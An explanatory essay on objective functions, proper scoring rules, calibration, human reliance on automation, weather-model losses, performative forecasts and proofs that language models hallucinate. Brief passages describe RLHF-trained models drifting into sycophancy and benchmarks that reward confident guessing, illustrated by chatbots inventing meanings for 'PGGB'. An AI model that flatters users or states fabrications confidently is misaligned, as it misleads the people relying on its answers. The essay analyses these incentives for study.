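# Objective functions and truth: what prediction systems are optimised for, and how people decide when to rely on them

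## Basic ideas about objectives, accuracy and reliance

A prediction system is a program that uses information to estimate something its user does not know, such as whether a patient will survive the month or which word comes next in a sentence. Its designers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, called the objective function, and adjust the program to make that quantity as high or as low as they can. Optimising this quantity may or may not produce true answers to the questions users later ask.

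Suppose someone who has had headaches for several weeks asks a chatbot what they could mean. (Digital Health Insights lists a similar question among the samples from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released in 2025.) The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its reply might name tension headache as the most likely cause and advise a visit to a doctor if the pain gets worse. Engineers first adjusted the model to predict text that people had written, then to produce answers that raters would approve of. Finally, they compared versions of it on tests, perhaps HealthBench or something like it, and released one that did well. No one checked whether this answer was correct for this person. It may well be, since much written text is true and raters tend to like correct answers, but only because what the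 engineers optimised and tested for happened to favour the correct answer in this case.

### Objective functions and training

Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, contrasts ordinary programming, in which a person writes the rules, with machine learning. In machine learning the programmer writes a flexible program, called a model, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and uses data to set their values. This also requires an objective function, which measures how well the model is doing, and an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve that measure. Programmers usually define the objective so that lower is better, and then call it a loss function. Flipping the sign gives a quantity to maximise, which is called a reward in some kinds of training.

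One of the textbook's examples is a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will survive the next 30 days. The data are records of past patients: age, vital signs, other illnesses, medications, recent procedures. Each record carries a label that gives the outcome, alive or dead after 30 days. The model reads a record and returns a probability. A common loss for such a task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If it gave survival 0.9 and the patient survived, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If the patient died, the model had given that outcome only 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.30. Training works on the average over all the records:

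J(θ) = (1/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, m for the number of records, xᵢ for one patient's record, yᵢ for its label, f for the model's output and L for the loss on that patient. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates for each parameter how the average loss would change if that parameter moved a little, moves it in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

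*Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that designers reduce J in the hope of indirectly improving the performance measure they care about, P, such as the share of new patients for whom the model is right. This can fail through overfitting, when the model fits or even memorises the patients in the records but does worse on others. J may also differ from P by design. A count of errors usually stays the same when a parameter changes slightly, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow, and engineers instead optimise a surrogate such as the logarithmic loss above. According to the same chapter, the model sometimes learns more from the surrogate than it would from the error count, and under the logarithmic loss its error rate on new cases often keeps falling long after its errors on the training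 cases have reached zero.

The label can also differ from what the user wants to know, and more data of the same kind will not fix this. The hospital's records show whether patients survived for 30 days, but the doctor may want to know whether a treatment would help. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that screens applicants with a model trained on its past hiring decisions. The model learns to reproduce earlier managers' choices, including any injustice in them. Such labels are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the ones that matter. Medical spending used in place of medical need is another example.

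The difference between these gaps matters especially for language models. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* explains that when the training set is so large that the model sees each example only once, each training step follows, on average, the gradient of the error on new examples, and overfitting is no longer a problem. Training on very large bodies of text comes close to this. But the error is still error in predicting the label, and for a language model the label is whatever somebody wrote next.

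### How developers train and select a language model

The first stage is pretraining. The model receives text from web pages, books and other sources, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This calculation does not take into account whether the text is true, so a popular mistake about headaches counts exactly as a correct statement does. Truth still has an influence, because people write many true things and a model that captures the facts will predict such text better.

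A pretrained model continues text and has not yet been trained to answer questions. Developers typically train it first on examples of good answers and then on feedback. The best-known form of feedback training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. The reward is therefore an estimate of what a rater would like. A rater who knows the medicine will mark down a false claim about headaches, but other raters may prefer whichever answer is more fluent or agreeable. This leads to concern about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers also use rewards that a program can check, such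 as whether computer code passes its tests or a calculation arrives at the known result. The objective is then much closer to the truth, but no such check is available when a model answers someone's question about a headache.

Selection by evaluation comes last. A developer runs several candidate versions on benchmarks (sets of questions with a fixed method of scoring) and uses the scores to help decide which version to release and what to try next. This doesn't adjust the model's parameters directly, but it is still optimisation, because choosing the highest-scoring of twenty versions favours whatever raises the score.

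HealthBench illustrates what such a score measures. It has 5,000 simulated conversations, each with criteria written by physicians, such as facts to include or jargon to avoid. According to OpenAI's description in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), another language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible. (Digital Health Insights says physicians do this grading, but OpenAI's own account is probably more reliable.) A high score therefore means that one model judged another model's replies to meet many of the criteria physicians had written in advance. This is evidence of quality, but it does not directly measure whether a given reply is true.

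Any such test must also score abstentions, where the system declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". If an abstention earns the same zero as a wrong answer, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. But a guess may be a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence.

### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and usefulness

A system can be good in at least four ways, and it can have some of these properties without the others. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so in a well-calibrated system 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones or, in a forecast of events, higher probabilities to the cases where the event occurs. Usefulness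 for a decision is whether someone acts better with the forecast than without it.

A hypothetical hospital shows how these can differ. It has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die within 30 days, and enough staff to watch 200 of them closely. Three forecasters give each patient a probability of death. The first knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of death, and gives everyone 10%. The second can identify a group of 200 patients, of whom 80 will die, and gives each of them 40%. It gives the other 800, of whom 20 will die, 2.5% each. The third identifies the same group but doubles every probability, to 80% and 5%. When accuracy is calculated, a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of death and anything lower as a prediction of survival.

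| Forecaster | Probability of death stated | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Deaths among the 200 patients watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% for all | 90% | Yes | About 20, since the staff must choose at random |
| Sorting | 40% for 200, 2.5% for 800 | 90% | Yes | 80 |
| Sorting, doubled | 80% for 200, 5% for 800 | 86% | No | 80 |

The base-rate forecaster has perfect calibration, since 10% of the patients given a 10% risk do die. But it gives every patient the same risk, so the staff cannot use it to choose whom to attend to. The second forecaster is far more helpful, yet its accuracy is also 90%, so accuracy does not distinguish the two. The third has the lowest accuracy and poor calibration, but it still directs the staff to the right patients because that decision needs only the ranking. Which forecaster is more useful changes with the decision. If the hospital has a hazardous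 operation that is worth its dangers only where the risk of death exceeds 60%, the third forecaster will send 200 people to it whose real risk is 40%, and the second will send nobody.

A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every reply is also perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help users decide which replies to check. This is one reason statisticians prefer to judge probabilities by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

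### Trust and reliance

Research on how people use machine advice predates chatbots. It grew out of studies of automated controls, which sought to help operators decide when to leave a task to the machine. In a 1997 article in *Human Factors*, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways in which the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who remain in charge of it.

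In their account, disuse commonly comes from false alarms, often because the designers set the alarm without considering the base rate of faults. In an invented example, a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 90% of faults but also goes off in 5% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, it will sound for 90 real faults and give 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. An operator who starts to ignore it is responding sensibly, but will miss the real faults.

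*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on automation too much or too little. In one example of over-reliance, pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Operators in paper mills made the opposite error when they rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They define reliance as a behaviour, which here means acting on the system's advice or leaving the task to it. Other researchers had used "trust" to mean a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the act itself. Lee and See separate trust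 from reliance because reliance also depends on other factors, including workload, shortage of time and operators' confidence in their own skill. For example, a person may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because they have no alternative.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, which is close to the statistical sense of calibration. They use "resolution" for the degree to which trust changes as the system's capability changes, much like discrimination in forecasts. Suppose a user receives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and correctly believes that the system is right 80% of the time. Like the base-rate forecaster, a user who knows only this cannot distinguish one case from another, and will naturally accept all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones.

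Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who accepts them all over-relies 20 times, and one who rejects them all under-relies 80 times. One common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) follows earlier work in defining appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement with a system is a poor sign of appropriate reliance. Someone who agrees with every answer from a highly accurate system will do well, but may not be judging the answers at all.

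People can base their trust on how a system has performed, how it works, or what its designers meant it to do. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose, and hold that people infer one from another. Such inferences are a weak basis for trusting the chatbot. The user with the headache can seldom verify past replies and does not see how the system works, so they are left with its purpose, which they would naturally guess is to give correct answers. The developer may sincerely intend that, but the model was still trained to predict text and to produce replies predicted to win approval.

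Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that matching trust to accuracy is the right aim, because it presupposes a known correct answer, a stable standard and a settled list of options. In their example, a hiker asks which of two paths is shorter, gets the right answer, follows that path into a storm without shelter and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the answer about distance but still made a poor decision. The objection is fair, and it often applies to medical advice. Whether high blood pressure is causing a headache has a correct answer, but how much worry justifies taking a day off work for a scan depends on the person. Benk and Sokol do accept the approach for well-defined problems, however, and larger decisions usually include some questions of fact on which the advice is either right or wrong.

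Two questions about prediction systems need separate answers. The first is when optimising the objective yields the truth, and the second is whether users can tell when it has. An engineer might answer the first for a particular system and leave its users no better off, because true and false replies can be written in the same fluent prose.

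## What a loss function asks a forecaster to report

Even when a forecaster knows the exact probability of every outcome, the best report depends on the loss function. It can be the true probability, an exaggerated one, or a value that can never occur.

### One set of beliefs, several best forecasts

A hospital wants to know how many days a new patient will need a bed. The forecaster correctly believes that the patient will stay 1 day with probability 0.4, 3 days with probability 0.3 and 10 days with probability 0.3. The hospital asks for a single number and will score it against the actual stay. The table compares four possible reports under four ways of scoring.

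| Reported stay (days) | Chance of an exact hit | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected loss if a day too few costs 9 and a day too many costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.4** | 3.3 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | **2.9** | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| 4.3 | 0 | 3.4 | **14.6** | 17.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 47.1 | **5.7** |

If the hospital rewards only exact hits, the best report is 1 day, the most likely stay. Under absolute error it is 3 days, the median, because the chance of a stay of at most 1 day is 0.4 and of at most 3 days is 0.7. Under squared error it is the mean, 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.3 days, although this patient cannot stay 4.3 days. The last column describes a hospital that counts a missing bed as nine times as bad as an empty one. Raising the forecast a little then reduces the loss by nine units if the stay turns out longer, and adds one unit if it doesn't.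 The best report is therefore 10 days, the shortest forecast that the stay has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding.

The forecaster's beliefs are the same throughout, and none of the four numbers is a mistake, but someone who receives one without knowing the loss can easily misuse it. A manager who hears "1 day" and expects 100 such patients might plan for 100 bed-days, when the patients will need 430 on average.

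*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a mismatch of this kind can make an expert look worse than someone who knows nothing. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Under squared error the statistician wins, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist wins, with an average loss of 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. If the error is measured as a fraction of the forecast, the optimist wins.

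The statistician loses under absolute error because the asset's value is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is less than half its mean. Once she knows that absolute error will decide the contest, she can report the median, and her loss falls to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever wants a forecast should either announce the loss function in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean, and use a loss function for which that quantity is the best report. The second option isn't always available. Banks often measure risk by the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and no loss function makes that quantity the unique best report.

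### Proper scoring rules

The hospital could ask for probabilities instead of a single number, and judge them by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty.

Take an event that either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). The forecaster believes that it will happen with probability q, and reports p. Write ℓ(y, p) for the loss. The forecaster's expected loss is

L(p, q) = q ℓ(1, p) + (1 − q) ℓ(0, p)

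The loss is proper if L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report does better than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the definition for outcomes of any kind in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They use rewards instead of losses, which reverses the inequality.

The Brier loss is (y − p)². Its expected value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

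L(p, q) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when p = q, so the Brier loss is strictly proper. The logarithmic loss is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q.

Absolute error, |y − p|, behaves very differently, though it looks just as reasonable. The next table gives the expected losses when the true probability is 0.7. For the error count in the last column, any report above one half is treated as a prediction that the event will happen, and a report of exactly one half is treated as a coin toss.

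| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error | Error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 | **0.30** |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | **0.30** |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** | **0.30** |

If an event's true probability is 0.7 and a forecaster reports p, the expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. The same is true of any belief above one half. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the "linear score", which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is improper despite its intuitive appeal. For a yes-or-no event, maximising this score is the same as minimising absolute error.

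The error count is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely minimises expected errors by reporting 70%, but any other report above 50% does equally well. A developer who chooses between systems on accuracy alone therefore has no reason to prefer one that reports 70% over one that reports 100%.

There are infinitely many strictly proper losses, and the Brier loss illustrates their general form. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. Plotted against q, it forms a dome that peaks at q = 0.5. If the report is fixed at p while q varies, the expected loss is p² + q(1 − 2p), a straight line that touches the dome at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the dome is the extra expected loss from reporting p instead of q. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical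 exceptions, every strictly proper loss has this form, and that any strictly curved dome produces one.

The shape of the dome determines which mistakes are penalised most. Some people act only when a probability exceeds a threshold, as with the hazardous operation in the earlier example, which was worth its dangers only above a 60% risk of death. Gneiting and Raftery cite Schervish's result that a proper loss is a weighted sum of the penalties for wrong decisions across all such thresholds. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic loss gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1, so it suits problems where the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is important. Two proper losses can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even though both reward honesty.

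For numerical quantities such as a length of stay, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up the Brier losses for every question of the form "will the stay be at most t days?". An equivalent formula is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. If the hospital's forecaster reports all three probabilities, the expected CRPS is 3.9 − 1.95 = 1.95. For a single number the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so the best single number, 3 days, has an expected loss of 2.9.

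### When minimising a proper loss gives calibrated forecasts

These results concern someone who has a belief and decides whether to report it. Training a model is a different problem because the algorithm can only search among the functions the model can compute, and possibly none of them gives the true probabilities.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which minimising a strictly proper loss leads to poor calibration. Half the cases are negative, with a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest logarithmic loss gives a probability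 of about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and about 90% at x = 1.5, where it is 100%. Logistic regression can also represent a model that always predicts 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, but training moves away from that model because its loss is higher.

The model went wrong because it could not make a simple correction. Only half the cases given 79% were positive, so relabelling 79% as 50% would have lowered the loss. Błasiok and colleagues make this idea precise. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its stated probabilities would lower its expected loss. If 60% of the cases given 60% are positive, then 60% is already the best label for that group, by the definition of properness. Conversely, if a group's label differs from its true frequency, replacing the label with that frequency lowers the loss.

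Real models are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They consider only relabellings whose adjustments change gradually, with similar probabilities receiving similar corrections, and measure calibration error in a way that suits this restriction. For squared loss, if G is the most that such a relabelling could save and C is the calibration error, then

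C² ≤ G ≤ 2C

If relabelling a model's forecasts would barely reduce its loss, the model must therefore be close to calibrated, even if its loss is far from the lowest possible. It may still be uninformative, like the base-rate forecaster.

This suggests why large neural networks are often well calibrated. A network with many layers can carry out a gradual relabelling internally, so thorough training would probably find any easy gain of this sort. Błasiok and colleagues call this part of their account a heuristic, but it fits the history. An earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated, and engineers had trained those networks until they fitted small datasets perfectly, which makes overfitting likely. Later networks learned from so much data that overfitting was much less of a problem.

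### Rain forecasts and blurred storms

Weather forecasters have scored probabilities for decades, and their records show that forecasts can lose calibration after leaving the model. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected 169,163 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, issued for 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Restating those forecasts as 5.5% would have cut their average Brier loss from 0.073 to 0.052. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

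Bickel and Kim suggest that the inflated 20% forecasts came from the way the company's meteorologists edited them. The meteorologists changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, and the program apparently treated all such values as nearly equivalent. The forecasts fit less well with the idea that forecasters feared complaints about unexpected rain more than complaints about a needless umbrella. Someone who minds squared errors about 4.3 times as much on wet days as on dry ones would turn a belief of 5.5% into a forecast of 20%, but would also turn a belief of 50% into a forecast of 81%, and the forecasts in that range show no such inflation.

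The editing still did more good than harm. People rarely edited the forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, and those did worse than quoting the average frequency of rain. A later paper, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), covers almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. In the accompanying tables for three regions, *TWC Central*, *TWC Southeast* and *TWC West*, rain followed The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts between 16% and 18% of the time. These figures pool forecasts made up to nine days ahead, so comparing them with the 5.5% for same-day forecasts would not show whether the bias had shrunk.

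The loss function itself causes a well-known fault in machine-learned weather models. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and that the town it hits will have winds of 30 metres per second while the other has 10. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so its expected total squared error is ½ × (400 + 400) = 400. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10 in each, so its total squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. The vaguer forecast has half the expected loss, even though neither town will have the winds it predicts.

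A misplaced storm counts as an error twice, once where it was forecast and again where it struck. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) show how squared error favours forecasts that vary less than the weather does. If the real weather has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the weather, the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is lowest at σ = ρ. When the correlation is 0.6, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error varies only 60% as much as the real weather. Small features such as the core of a storm are the hardest to predict, so their variation is reduced the most.

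Subich and colleagues then replaced the loss with one that separates errors in the strength of features at each scale from errors in their position, so that a model can't lower its loss by smoothing out features it fails to locate. They used it to retrain GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, starting from the existing parameters and leaving the network's design unchanged. The finest detail the model could represent realistically went from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of cyclone strength and extreme winds improved.

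*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The learned models predicted extremes too rarely and mostly erred by missing them, while the physics-based model predicted them more often and mostly erred through false alarms. Separating the scores into components showed that the differences came mainly from calibration rather than from the learned models' ability to discriminate. This suggests that correcting their output could recover much of the information about extremes that the smoothing hides.

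Which model did better depended on the scoring method. The physics-based model tended to do better when the comparison included only occasions on which an extreme had occurred. Some earlier studies had used this method, which never penalises a false alarm. Similarly, if a hospital scored its length-of-stay forecasts only on patients who stayed more than five days, the best-scoring forecast would be 10 days for every patient. The learned models generally did better on scores that emphasise extremes but still count false alarms. However, Biegert and colleagues note that the weighted squared error may favour models trained on squared error, and can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

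Another remedy is to forecast several possible futures, called an ensemble, instead of one average. In the example of the two towns, half the members of a good ensemble would show the storm over one town and half over the other. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) describes a model that produces such ensembles up to 15 days ahead. It had greater skill than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. The model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a forecast over many small steps. As Subich and colleagues point out, its training loss is squared error too. But here squared error applies to the removal of noise at each step, where the method needs an average, and different starting noise leads to different, sharp forecasts. So the effect of a loss depends on what the model has to predict as well as on the formula.

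ECMWF trained an ensemble directly on a proper score. The loss in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) is a version of the CRPS, corrected for the limited number of ensemble members. The model beat the physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in medium-range forecasts. ECMWF put it into operation as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts per run, alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 replaced it on 12 May 2026 and runs four times a day, forecasting 15 days ahead (ECMWF, *aifs ens 2.0*). According to the user guide, ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the CRPS loss prevents individual members from showing the smoothing seen in the centre's single-forecast model.

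*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduces Google DeepMind's later model FGN, still treats GenCast as the state of the art. But FGN and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 both train on the CRPS, and ECMWF says AIFS-CRPS was more accurate than diffusion models in its own tests.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts, just as a rain forecast does not affect the rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy, who in 1956 ruled out any influence on the event by the forecaster or the person paying for the forecast. Predictions that influence their outcomes are called performative, and a strictly proper loss no longer guarantees honesty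 for them.

Suppose a widely read analyst publishes the probability p that a bank will fail. Some depositors respond by withdrawing their money, and the actual probability of failure becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 60%, because announcing it makes the actual probability 60%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the analyst announces 100%, the actual probability becomes 80%, and the expected loss is (1 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20. The analyst therefore gets a better score with a forecast that is 20 percentage points too high and makes the bank more likely to fail.

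The earlier formula, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), explains this. Before, the forecaster could affect only the first term. Now the announcement also changes q, and pushing q towards 0 or 1 lowers the second term by more than the inaccuracy adds to the first. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper rules can reward experts for this kind of manipulation.

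In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the expert believes after making it, as 60% does here. They prove that the reports with the best expected scores are generally not fixed points. If the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules can bring the best reports arbitrarily close to a fixed point for events with two outcomes, but no rule can do this for three or more.

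A model that learns from a fixed archive cannot change the outcomes in it, so its loss gives no incentive to manipulate them. The incentive appears when developers adjust a system according to outcomes that its own published forecasts have influenced. Even then, much depends on how they adjust it. Suppose the analyst replaces each forecast with the failure rate that followed it. Starting from 30%, the forecasts go to 45%, then 52.5%, and approach a fixed point at 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise find that some other notions of optimality, under which the forecaster takes the current outcome probabilities as given, favour fixed points.

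But an accurate fixed point can still be a bad outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about this danger in medicine. A small invented case shows how it could arise.

A hospital treats 200 patients with the same illness, and 100 of them have a warning sign in their blood. Everyone receives intensive treatment. Sixty of the patients with the sign die, and 20 of those without it die. A model trained on these records correctly learns risks of 60% and 20%. The hospital then decides that intensive treatment is futile for anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, and stops giving it to patients with the sign. Without intensive treatment, 90% of them die. Later, engineers retrain the model on the new records.

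| | Before the model is used | After the hospital acts on it | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk with the sign | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Deaths with the sign, out of 100 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Deaths without the sign, out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average Brier loss | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Calibrated? | Yes | No | Yes |

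Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Each group of 200 patients now has 30 more deaths than before, yet accuracy, discrimination and the Brier loss have all improved. The only sign of trouble is the loss of calibration, which retraining removes. A doctor checking the retrained model's record would see that it predicts a 90% risk of death and that 90% of these patients die, which would seem to confirm that treating them is hopeless.

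If the 60% forecast had instead led doctors to give extra care, and only 20 of the 100 patients had died, the model would have looked badly calibrated because it had helped. Monitoring a clinical model's accuracy is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps patients. Comparing death rates between similar hospitals with and without the model, ideally assigned at random, would show the 30 extra deaths directly.

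### Two assumptions about the outcome

Proofs about proper losses assume that the outcome in the loss is the one the user cares about. In the hospital, the model estimated the risk of death under the treatment that past patients had received. The doctors needed to know how much the risk would rise without that treatment, but every patient in the records had been treated, so no proper loss applied to those records could provide the answer. The same problem is easier to see when the label is a proxy, such as medical spending.

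The proofs also assume that someone observes the outcome. If 30 of every 100 patients die within a month, but 10 of them die at home and the hospital records them as survivors, a model that minimises the Brier loss on the hospital's records will report a 20% risk of death. It will look calibrated in every check against those records.

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token, and the outcome is always available to score the prediction. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper, so the best possible report is the actual probability that a person would write that token next, whether or not the resulting statement is true.

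## Proofs about why language models guess

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), of OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, prove that under certain assumptions a language model trained only on true sentences would still produce false ones. They also argue that the tests developers use after pretraining reward models for guessing. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them answered correctly or said that it didn't know.

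### From producing text to judging it

The proof covers an idealised form of pretraining in which every plausible text is either valid or an error. The training data contains only valid texts, which may include any number of replies such as "I don't know". The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and training minimises the cross-entropy, the average logarithmic loss −log p̂(x) over the training data.

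A model would make no errors if it gave every text exactly the probability with which people write it, or if it answered every question with "I don't know". A model trained on a finite amount of text will do neither. It hasn't seen enough text to match every probability, and always answering "I don't know" would give it a very high loss because most of the training text is something else.

Kalai and colleagues then ask how well such a model could judge whether a text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Nobody builds a language model to take this test, but its probabilities can serve as a classifier. Let E be the number of possible errors and V the number of valid texts. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it.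 Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

The factor of two arises because errors and valid texts each make up half the test. There are E errors, so each has a weight of 1/(2E). If the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that weight. The classifier can also reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. These texts have half the weight in the test that they have in the training distribution. If δ is zero, the model puts as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, but at most V/E of it can go to valid texts, and the rest goes to errors.

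As an example of the bound, suppose that people always state a certain person's birthday correctly, but the model's training text didn't include it, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

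Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If half the writers in this example replied "I don't know", a calibrated model would abstain half the time and make up a date the other half. It would learn how often people abstain, which is a poor indicator of what the model itself has failed to learn.

### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution but 70% of the model's output. Scaling their probabilities down a little would reduce the cross-entropy, so training has not yet found a minimum. They show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss along this adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues similarly show that a model is calibrated when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower a proper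 loss.

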